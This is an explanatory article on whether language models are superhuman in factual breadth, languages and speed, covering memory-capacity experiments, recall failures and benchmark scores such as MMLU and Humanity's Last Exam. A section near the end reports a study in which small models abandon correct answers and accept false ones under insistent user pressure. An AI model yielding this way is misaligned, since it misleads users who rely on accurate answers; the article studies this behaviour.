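# Superhuman breadth of knowledge and speed in current language models

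## What is claimed, and with whom models are compared

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which small piece is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The most advanced, known in the industry as frontier models, answer questions about law, virology, music theory and many other subjects, hold conversations in dozens of languages, and write faster than anyone can type. No human does all of this, and some researchers have concluded that the models are already superhuman in these respects. Others reply that knowing many facts is not the same as ability. The disagreement is partly about the models and partly about which humans to compare them with, since a model that knows about more subjects than any one person may still do worse than a specialist in a given field, a person with a search engine, or a team.

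### Models, tokens and parameters

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the English ending "ing", punctuation marks and the space between words as examples. On average, a token is about three quarters of an English word. Developers fix the complete list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training.

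*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines the model itself as a mathematical function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Given the words "The capital of Germany is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the function again on the longer sequence. A 750-word essay takes about a thousand rounds.

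The function's output depends on its parameters, most of which are weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network influences another. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). To train a network, developers start with random values, feed it a passage from a real document, and look at the probability it assigned to the word that came next. Backpropagation then calculates, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase or decrease would have raised that probability, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, explained these steps to the broadcaster Jon Stewart in an October 2025 interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. *Adding LLMs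 to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) notes that the largest models are trained on billions or trillions of words.

A model learns facts by learning to predict text, not by having people enter them. Training makes "Berlin" the likely continuation because that adjustment improves prediction on every document that mentions the German capital. The same process teaches the model spelling and grammar. A model therefore picks up something about nearly every subject people have written a lot about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes training sets with an immense number of examples from across the internet. A second stage, post-training, then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Hinton says most of the learning happens in the first stage.

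After training, a model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Its parametric knowledge is what it can answer from those weights alone, without search or supplied documents. Commercial products usually offer more than parametric knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A test score for the model alone measures something different from a score for the system with web access, and press reports often omit which was tested.

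### Three separate claims

Describing language models as superhuman in breadth and speed involves three claims: that a model can answer factual questions in more fields than any person, that it can handle more languages, and that it produces text faster. Each rests on its own evidence, and any one could be false even if the others are true.

Hinton made the best-known version of the claim about fields. In May 2023, just after he left Google, he told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knows "hundreds of times more" than any single human. Hamilton (2023) reported the remark for the Associated Press in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that he said at a conference that month that such models know a thousand times as much as a human. In June 2025,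 he said on Steven Bartlett's podcast that GPT-4, still his example, knows "thousands of times more than you do", according to another transcript from The Singju Post.

None of these reports describes a count, and it is hard to see what one would count. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Germany's capital is Berlin" might be one fact or two. The claimed factor grows roughly tenfold while the model stays the same, so it is an impression of scale. It is still plausible that chatbots know more than a person, and Hinton built an argument on this. He estimates that chatbots of GPT-4's generation have at most about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. He told Scott Pelley of CBS, in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reproduces, that if the chatbot still knows far more, it probably has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

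The arithmetic is striking. A model that knew only as much as a person would already hold a hundred times as much per connection, and at a thousand times the knowledge the ratio reaches 100,000. But the brain's connections also control walking and vision, and hold the memories of one particular life, none of which a quiz would pick up. So the comparison probably understates what the brain stores. (Estimates in bits of what a network's weights can hold are a separate matter.)

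Claims about languages usually cite a number. In the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio* (2025), a video interview, the Montreal computer scientist says that the leading systems understand 200 languages and adds, "No one in the world can do that." Red Hot Cyber reports that Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, likewise calls translating hundreds of languages impossible for any individual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance tends to decline in languages with less text in the training data, so the systems' understanding of those 200 languages may range from near-native fluency to something much weaker.

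The claim about speed concerns decoding speed, the number of tokens a model writes per second for one user. A model that writes 40 tokens a second produces about 30 English words a second, or 1,800 a minute. Hinton told Bartlett that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information, that people pass on maybe 10 bits a second in conversation, and that models share "trillions of bits a second". This last figure is for copies of one model that learn from different data and share what they have learned by averaging their weights, which is far faster than any reader receives text.

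Even all three claims together would fall well short of superintelligence, which *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025) defines as superiority to all humans.

### Five possible comparisons

"More than a person" can mean at least five things, and the answer changes with each.

The easiest standard for a model to exceed is the median adult, the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by score. Most adults could answer few questions on virology or Roman law, so a model needs only modest knowledge of each to outscore them. Hinton's "than you do" is close to this comparison, though he conceded that Bartlett knew more in a few areas, such as interviewing chief executives.

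Comparing models with the best specialist in each field sets a much higher standard. A tester puts the chemistry questions to chemists and the law questions to lawyers, then combines the results into a pooled-expert baseline, a score that no actual person has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that leading systems answer PhD-level science questions as well as subject-matter experts. Hinton was more reserved in October 2025. He told Stewart that the models are "not very good experts at everything", which in context seems to mean that they are experts in every subject but not very good ones. He said a friend who knows a lot about some subject is "probably a bit better", though the friend will still be impressed. The two statements are compatible because Hinton was informally judging knowledge of a whole subject, while the report refers to standardised tests, which leave out much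 of what specialists know.

The single-human baseline falls between the two. It is the best single person across all fields, taking the whole test alone, and it is the relevant comparison for Hinton's phrase "any single human".

The remaining comparisons allow the human side a search engine or colleagues to work with. In the search-assisted baseline, a person with a search engine has to find and recognise the answer but doesn't need to remember it. If the model's lead disappears in this comparison, the lead came from having facts available. An organised group, such as a hospital or a university faculty, can cover every field at once. Unlike the pooled experts, who never meet, its members pass questions to the right colleague and catch each other's mistakes, but they lose time doing so.

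The result depends heavily on whom the model is compared with. For example, suppose a test has 100 questions in each of five fields. Each specialist answers only the questions in their own field, and the person who does best across all five fields is a chemist who reads widely.

| Field | Model | Specialist in that field | Best all-round person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | 80 | 95 | 90 |
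| Medieval history | 82 | 94 | 70 |
| Virology | 81 | 93 | 65 |
| Contract law | 78 | 92 | 45 |
| Music theory | 79 | 91 | 40 |
| Average | 80 | 93 | 62 |

The model scores 18 points higher than the best all-round person but 12 to 15 points lower than the specialist in each field. It would therefore be accurate to report either that the model outscored the best human or that human experts beat it in every field.

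The size of the model's lead over the chemist also depends on which fields the test designer includes. If the designer adds five more fields in which the model again scores 80 and the chemist scores 30, the chemist's average falls to 46 and the model's lead almost doubles, to 34 points, although the model has not changed. The specialists' lead need not change, because each new field brings its own specialist. A ratio like "hundreds of times" has the same weakness as the lead over the chemist, because it grows with the number of subjects tested.

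### Breadth, depth, recall and competence

Factual breadth is the number of fields in which a person or system can answer factual questions correctly. Depth is how well a person or system performs in one field compared with that field's specialists. In the table, breadth is the number of rows in which the model does well, and depth is the gap between its score and the specialist's in any one row.

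The claims about fields and languages concern breadth. They count the subjects or languages a model covers, without measuring how well it covers each. The claim about speed concerns how fast a model writes, such as thirty words a second, whether or not the words are right. A slow writer can catch up with more time, but a person who lacks breadth needs the help of more colleagues, or more years of study than a lifetime allows.

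Breadth depends on depth more than the definitions suggest, because someone has to decide what counts as being able to answer. With a pass mark of 75, the invented model covers five fields and the chemist covers one. If the pass mark rises to 90, the model covers none and the chemist still covers one. Any claim that a model "knows" so many fields or "understands" so many languages depends on a pass mark, and the people quoted above seldom say what it is.

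The other distinction is between recall, which is producing a fact learned earlier, and competence, which is using knowledge to do tasks correctly, including unfamiliar ones. A medical student can recite the usual dose of a drug from recall, but a doctor needs competence to lower that dose for a patient with failing kidneys and two other illnesses, a combination new to her. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can exceed physicians' diagnostic accuracy in specific simulated settings, but they lack the reliability and consistency needed for real clinical use.

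Bengio makes the same distinction when he describes intelligence as knowledge together with the ability to apply it. In the October 2025 interview in which he credited the leading systems with 200 languages, he also said that their reasoning and planning were far below those of average people. His assessment is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but it shows how much the two abilities can differ. Hinton drew a similar contrast in a 2023 conference talk. AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* summarizes the talk as saying that GPT-4 has an IQ of 80 to 90, where the average is 100. In the same talk, he credited such models with a thousand times a person's knowledge.

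Examiners can usually infer a person's competence from a test of their knowledge. An essay from the University of Sydney (2026) says that a student who scores well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. The essay denies that a model's score supports the same prediction. Examiners rely on the fact that a person who remembers that much law has normally spent years working through cases, but a model can reach the same score without that experience.

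Hinton would disagree that models have recall and little else. He argued to Bartlett that a network with a trillion connections and thousands of times a person's knowledge has to compress what it stores, and that the efficient way to do so is to encode what different things have in common. Before GPT-4 could search the web, he had asked it why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, a question he said most people have no idea how to answer. It answered that the time and energy scales differ greatly but that both are chain reactions, because a hotter heap generates heat faster and more neutrons generate neutrons faster.

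Hinton believes that GPT-4 had grasped the analogy during training, which would make its answer evidence of competence. The model may instead have recalled a comparison that someone, perhaps a physics teacher, had already written and that was in its training text. One good answer cannot show which happened. Checking would require searching the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers' openness about that data as limited and inconsistent.

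## How a model stores and recalls facts

A language model stores facts in the same weights that produce its grammar, with no separate list or index to search. It learns a fact through repetition during training and recalls it only if the prompt steers the computation towards it.

### From repeated exposure to an answer

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses as its running example an invented woman, Anya Briar Forger, whose biography says she was born on October 2, 1996. Each time the words "Anya Briar Forger was born on" appear in training, the program adjusts the weights slightly to make "October" more likely to come next. Later passages change the same weights in other ways, so the model retains the link between the name and the date only if it recurs often enough for the adjustments to add up.

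Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance of a fact an exposure. They suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might expose a model 1,000 times to the fact that Washington is the American capital, and that one pass through Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, might expose it a million times. An obscure person's birthday may appear once.

A model can store facts in different parts of its network. Nearly all current models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, which combine information from different words in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each word's numbers separately. Researchers had generally thought that facts were stored in the feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li removed those layers, and their models still stored about as much per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. After only 100 exposures, removing the layers reduced storage by more than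 a third.

If a question about Anya's birthday triggers the same calculation as the training sentences did, the model ranks "October" as the most likely answer, but the question may not trigger it. In earlier experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a single biography of each invented person, repeated word for word. The models could recite the text but could answer almost no questions about it. Models trained on many different wordings of the same facts could answer such questions after some further training on sample questions.

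### How much the weights can hold

To measure capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li generated up to 20 million fictional people and drew each one's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, so that no model could guess or work out the facts. They measured capacity in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries 16 bits, and a university drawn from a list of 300 carries just over 8. Excluding the name, the facts about each person total 47.6 bits.

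They then scored each model by the probability it gave to the true answer. A model that gave all 300 universities equal probability scored zero for that fact. One that gave the right university a probability of one half scored about 7.2 of the 8.2 bits available.

After 1,000 exposures, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their shape, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters has room for nearly 4 million such people. Allen-Zhu and Li predict from this rate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The capacity estimate is based on their experiments, but the comparison also depends on a judgement that some 20 billion words of encyclopedia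 and textbook contain less than one bit of knowledge per word.

Their training text also consisted only of biographies, whereas much of the web contains little worth learning. When they mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models that saw the useful facts 100 times stored only a twentieth as much of them as they did without the junk. Repeating the useful facts more often recovered most of the loss. Adding a label such as "wikipedia.org" to the start of each useful passage also helped, reducing the loss from twentyfold to twofold, even though the models weren't told which labels marked good text.

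Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by training models on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. Random strings have no grammar or shared facts, so a model can only memorise them. The team kept adding strings until the amount the model memorised stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings, and the models averaged around 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the memory used to store each parameter, from 16 bits to 32, raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The team treats the result as a lower bound because training may not find the best possible weights.

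The biographies probably gave a lower figure partly because a model that learns them must also learn to write English sentences. The task affects the figure in other ways too. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data approach to arbitrary labels and reported 0.78 bits per parameter.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a working range of 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. All of these capacity experiments used small models, so any figure for a frontier model is an extrapolation.

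Even the higher estimate leaves far too little room for the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. When the team switched from random strings to web text, their models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. After that, the models retained less about each passage and began to predict unseen text better, presumably because they were storing what many passages have in common. This is the kind of compression Hinton had in mind, and it favours facts that many passages repeat.

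### Comparison with human memory

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates that people hold around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, in memory. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, based his estimates on measured rates at which people take in information and lose it over the very long term and, separately, on how much information people must have in memory to perform as they do on various tasks.

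At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters can store 2 trillion bits, about 2,000 times as much. Models of that size exist, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The multiple varies greatly depending on which experiment it is based on.

| What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | A trillion parameters, as a multiple of a billion bits |
|---|---|---|
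| Random token strings | 3.6 | 3,600 |
| Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 2,000 |
| Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 1,000 |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 780 |
| Invented biographies, 100 exposures, mixed with junk | 0.05 | 50 |

These multiples compare different kinds of quantity. The model's figure is a maximum, measured with text that researchers designed to fill its capacity, while Landauer's is an estimate of what adults have retained after decades of forgetting. A maximum for the brain would have to be based on its physical structure, and by that measure the brain holds more than the model. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, an essay on Landauer's work, cites counts of between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports a Salk Institute figure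 of around a quadrillion bytes, 4,000 times the capacity of the trillion-parameter model. However, the essay on Landauer's work cautions that the brain is highly redundant and that many synapses may add nothing to memory.

The contents differ too. Landauer's methods covered memory for pictures as well as words, while a model's weights must also hold the grammar of dozens of languages. The factor of 2,000 makes it plausible that a large model could hold more facts than a person, but it isn't enough to work out how many more a particular model holds.

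The amount of text each has read is easier to compare. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours a day reads 30,000 words daily and about 660 million in 60 years. The 15 trillion tokens above are roughly 11 trillion words, about 17,000 times as many, and would take that reader about a million years. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) estimates that a typical English-speaking child encounters no more than 100 million words by the age of 12.

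However, people seem to retain more of what they read. Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, divided by 660 million words, gives 1.5 bits per word, several hundred times the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity per word of training text. This calculation overstates how much people retain from each word, because they also learn by looking and listening, but it suggests that the model's breadth comes more from the quantity of text than from efficient learning.

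### Evidence from reading times

The models' memory has become a problem for psychologists who study reading. Readers slow down at words they don't expect. Researchers time them by having them press a key to reveal each word or by tracking their eyes, and check how well a model's word probabilities account for the delays. For years, models that predicted text better also accounted for the delays better. Oh and Linzen describe how this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 onwards, so that past a certain point, models that were better at predicting the next word accounted for the delays less well. They reproduced the reversal with a wide range of models on two sets of data, one from people reading stories and expository articles and the other from people reading newspaper editorials.

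Oh and Linzen's explanation for why large models' predictions differ from human readers' is that the models have learned too many facts. In the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", many readers don't expect the last word, but a large model gives it a high probability. One analysis they cite found that models predicted proper names much better than people did, and that the mismatch was worse for larger models. In other studies, models trained on less text matched readers better. Some training on biology and physics textbooks improved the match with readers who knew those subjects, but too much worsened it again. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary and correlational, since cutting the training text changes a model in many ways besides removing facts.

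They also point to short-term memory. A transformer can refer back to every earlier word in its context window, the text it processes at once, and its memory of those words does not fade. When a long passage repeats, models give each repeated word a probability close to one, while human readers speed up much less than they would if they remembered the wording. People also stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, while the models' probabilities imply only mild difficulty. Restricting a model's access to earlier words brings it closer to human readers. This advantage helps models process the current text but does not add to their parametric knowledge. Both kinds of memory exceed those of the average reader, but the experiments do not compare models with people who already know the relevant facts, such as where Elvis was born.

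### Rare topics

Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs to store its information. Models store facts more densely, and they recall them less reliably than their capacity would suggest, especially facts that appear rarely in the training text.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effect with scholarly references. They asked 38 models to list ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ran from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service looked up each reference and scored its title, authors, year and other details, and a language model judged whether it fitted the topic. The product of the two scores gave a quality between 0 and 1. For 16 models with known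 sizes, the best-fitting formula was:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve with values between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural dropout prevention. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold improves recall about as much as increasing the number of works on the topic 1,600-fold.

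Smith and colleagues attribute the formula to interference. A network represents more concepts than it has independent dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and retrieving one also brings in traces of others. Repetition strengthens a concept's signal, and extra parameters reduce the overlap. They acknowledge that their data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

The errors fit this account. Meta's smallest Llama model gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Correct references from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled more of the less-cited literature. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best performer, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues calculate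 that scoring 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, still 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Size and topic together account for 60% of the variation in quality, which leaves much of it to differences in training. The number of published works on a topic only approximates how often the topic appears in the training text, and a topic with 32 works also has fewer correct answers for a model to give. One member of the team co-founded the service that checked the references, but his colleagues tested it against human reviewers without him and found that it never passed a fabricated reference as real.

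### Facts stored but out of reach

When a model gives a wrong reference, it may never have stored the right one, or it may have stored it and failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the missing name and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions, two about where Oasis first played and two about who first played at the Boardwalk. A model had to answer all four correctly in more than half of its attempts.

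By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34% when they answered immediately. When they generated intermediate text before answering, known as thinking, the failures dropped to 11 or 12%. Storage was the larger problem in small models. In Google's Gemma 3 series, the share of facts missing from the weights fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

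With rare facts, too, Gemini 3 Pro had more trouble with recall than with storage. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% from the first group and 84.6% from the second.

Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded once on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. The article text might also help a model infer an answer it had never stored, although Calderon and colleagues screened out facts that looked guessable. Thinking let models recall 40 to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, but at most 20% of those they had not stored, which is better evidence for Calderon and colleagues' interpretation.

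These results are compatible with the reference experiment. The subject of even a little-read Wikipedia page is better documented than a topic with 32 publications. Frontier models have probably stored most facts from such pages but may lack many facts about topics with so few publications, and more thinking will help them recall only the Wikipedia facts.

### Reversed questions

Many recall failures depend on the direction of the question. Berglund and colleagues use the term "reversal curse" for the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Next-token training could explain this. A text that mentions Oasis first and the Boardwalk second trains the model to produce "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but not the reverse.

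The problem is smaller in current models but persists. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Thinking narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models they tested did worse on reversed questions. With multiple-choice answers, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine models did better in reverse. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but struggle to produce it in one. The multiple-choice results may not be enough to support that conclusion, because a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can check it in the familiar direction, from the band to the club.

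### Wording and conversation

Rewording a question matters less than one might expect. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's phrasing with natural rewordings, and found no significant difference. Text before the question can matter much more, at least in small models.

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) chose factual questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then contradicted the model with a false answer up to four times, with growing insistence. Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 300 of 313 questions, and Qwen 3.5 9B on 159 of 287. They then repeated 46 of the questions on which Llama had given in. It answered 16 correctly with the whole argument still in the conversation, and 42 when a neutral exchange replaced the argument. The weights were the same both times, so the argument had blocked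 recall of facts that the model still held.

Qwen 3.5 4B accepted the false answer 27 percentage points more often when the pressure was spread over several turns than when it came all at once at the end. Dutta and colleagues found that rewording the final question made no reliable difference once they had separated its effect from that of delay.

Of the models tested this way, only the 3-billion-parameter Llama did better by a statistically significant amount when the argument was removed, after correction for the number of comparisons. Six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, accepted a false answer 87 times in total. When asked again, they gave the right answer in 79 of those cases with the argument still in place, and in 75 in a fresh conversation.

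## Test scores across academic fields

Researchers measure a model's factual breadth by giving it exam questions from dozens of fields and averaging the scores. The human score reported for comparison is usually pooled from experts in different fields.

### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which was the standard test for several years. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the American medical licensing exam, and 14,079 of these make up the test itself. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign forbidding salesmen, drives up to a hermit's house and sets off explosives the hermit has buried in the driveway. The model has to choose among four answers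 on whether the salesman can claim damages.

In the original scoring method, the testing program shows the model up to five solved examples from the same subject, then the new question followed by "Answer:". It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable letter as the answer. A model therefore can't abstain, and blind guessing earns 25%. (A newer test, AA-Omniscience, also measures hallucination, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.)

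GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on the MMLU benchmark in 2020. Its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, which is about what guessing would produce. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it could complete the list of arithmetic operations in the correct order but failed to apply that order, continuing "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

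Models have since passed 90% on MMLU (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). Hendrycks and colleagues gave a slightly lower figure, 89.8%, for human experts.

### Where the human scores come from

The 89.8% figure is an estimate, and nobody scored it. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile scores on the exams that supplied their questions, such as about 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they couldn't find that score, they made what they call an educated guess. The medical part of the estimate therefore describes strong medical candidates, the legal part describes strong law candidates, and some parts aren't based on any measured group.

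The paper's other human score, 34.5% correct, was measured by testing people without special training who were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. If they guessed blindly whenever they didn't know, they knew about 13% of the answers and got the other 22 percentage points by guessing on the remaining 87% of the questions.

These two figures allow a rough estimate of the single-human baseline. Suppose a person performs like an expert in k of the 57 subjects and like the Mechanical Turk workers in the rest. If every subject counts equally, the person's average is:

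score = (89.8 × k + 34.5 × (57 − k)) / 57

An expert in three of the 57 subjects scores an estimated 37.4% overall. Each further subject of expertise adds just under one point, so a person would need to be an expert in about ten subjects to equal GPT-3. On this estimate, GPT-3 already had a higher average than most specialists in 2020, although it was below the estimated expert level in every subject.

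This estimate of a person's score is probably too low. MMLU's subjects overlap, so a good doctor might do well in anatomy, medical genetics, professional medicine and high school biology. Graduates also remember some of what they learned at school. A more generous assumption, expert performance in ten subjects and 60% in the other 47, gives an overall score of 65%. The 60% is invented, but a person would need to do far better than that outside their own fields to reach the 90% that models now score.

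There appears to be no published result for one person on all of MMLU, or on all of any similar test. At a minute per question, MMLU would take a person 235 hours, or nearly six working weeks.

### Humanity's Last Exam

A test barely distinguishes the leading models if they all score above 90% on it. According to Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, this problem affected GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, therefore created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and released it in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to the research institute Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists at over 500 institutions wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

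The questions require graduate-level training or very narrow knowledge. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short answer that matches the answer key, so guessing raises scores much less than on MMLU. Scale AI says the test should measure both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge.

The organisers tested each proposed question on leading models and passed it on to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse than chance. The first models to take the finished exam were bound to score badly because of this filter, so their low scores didn't show that a person would have done better.

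The human standard on HLE is the answer key, which pools experts' knowledge even more thoroughly than the MMLU estimate does. The second most prolific contributor wrote 73 of the 2,500 questions (about 3%), according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam*, and nothing suggests that he could have answered most of the others.

HLE's questions are also spread less evenly across subjects than the number of subjects suggests. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 2,158 questions without images, of which 976 are on mathematics. Solving all the mathematics questions and missing the rest would give a score of 45% on the questions without images. No mathematician is likely to do that, because the questions come from many branches of mathematics, but a model can raise its HLE score a lot by improving in mathematics alone.

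### The rise in HLE scores

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test of the same name, reports a score of 8.0% for OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. By April 2025, the best score on the preview version of the exam was 18.8% (Scale AI, *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, 2025). *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard in early 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46.4% as of 1 May 2026, according to Scale AI's results as reproduced in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

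The highest score so far comes from a different question set, HLE-Diamond. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched this refined selection of 1,000 questions on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads its table with 80.2%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 72.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 71.3%. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is fourth with 44.9%, and the lowest score in the table is 8.8%.

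| Date | Questions | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original HLE | o1 | 8.0% |
| April 2025 | Preview version | Best model listed | 18.8% |
| Early 2026 | Public leaderboard | Best model listed | about 38% |
| May 2026 | Public leaderboard | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% |
| Autumn 2026 | HLE-Diamond | Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.2% |

The scores in the last step of the table changed both because the models improved between May and the autumn and because the organisers changed the questions. Removing faulty questions raises a model's score by an amount that depends on how faulty the original exam was.

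### Errors in the answer key

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong. The exam's organisers partly reproduced the finding.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation, and several models attempted the question eight times. The team's own experts then made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent groups then proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable, which produced 1,143 corrected questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, often because the team lacked the expertise to check them.

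One of the errors was in the answer to a question about a technique that speeds up a large model by letting a smaller one draft its text. The task was to say how often the large model should accept the draft when both models are the same. The answer in the key was less than always, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. The auditors changed it to always, as the mathematics of the method requires.

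Fewer than 1,832 of the 2,500 answers are faulty, because many of the corrected questions had a defect only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's mark. The effect on scores is a better measure of the damage. Correcting the exam raised the models' results by 8 to 11.5 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the wording or the answer had changed. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, rose from 40.4% to 48.2% on the questions without images. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the two ranges imply that about a quarter of the scored questions had changed.

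Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested. They also used models to help find the errors and draft corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but the new answer key may still favour answers that models tend to give.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that the organisers update with outside feedback. They have replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. HLE-Rolling is meant to give researchers a test to use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which a model can improve only by matching errors in the answer key.

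### Knowledge or reasoning

A model could score high on HLE by knowing obscure facts, solving hard problems, or both. HLE-Diamond separates knowledge questions from reasoning questions, but the results table gives only one score per model, so it is unclear how much of Claude Fable 5.2's 80.2% reflects factual breadth.

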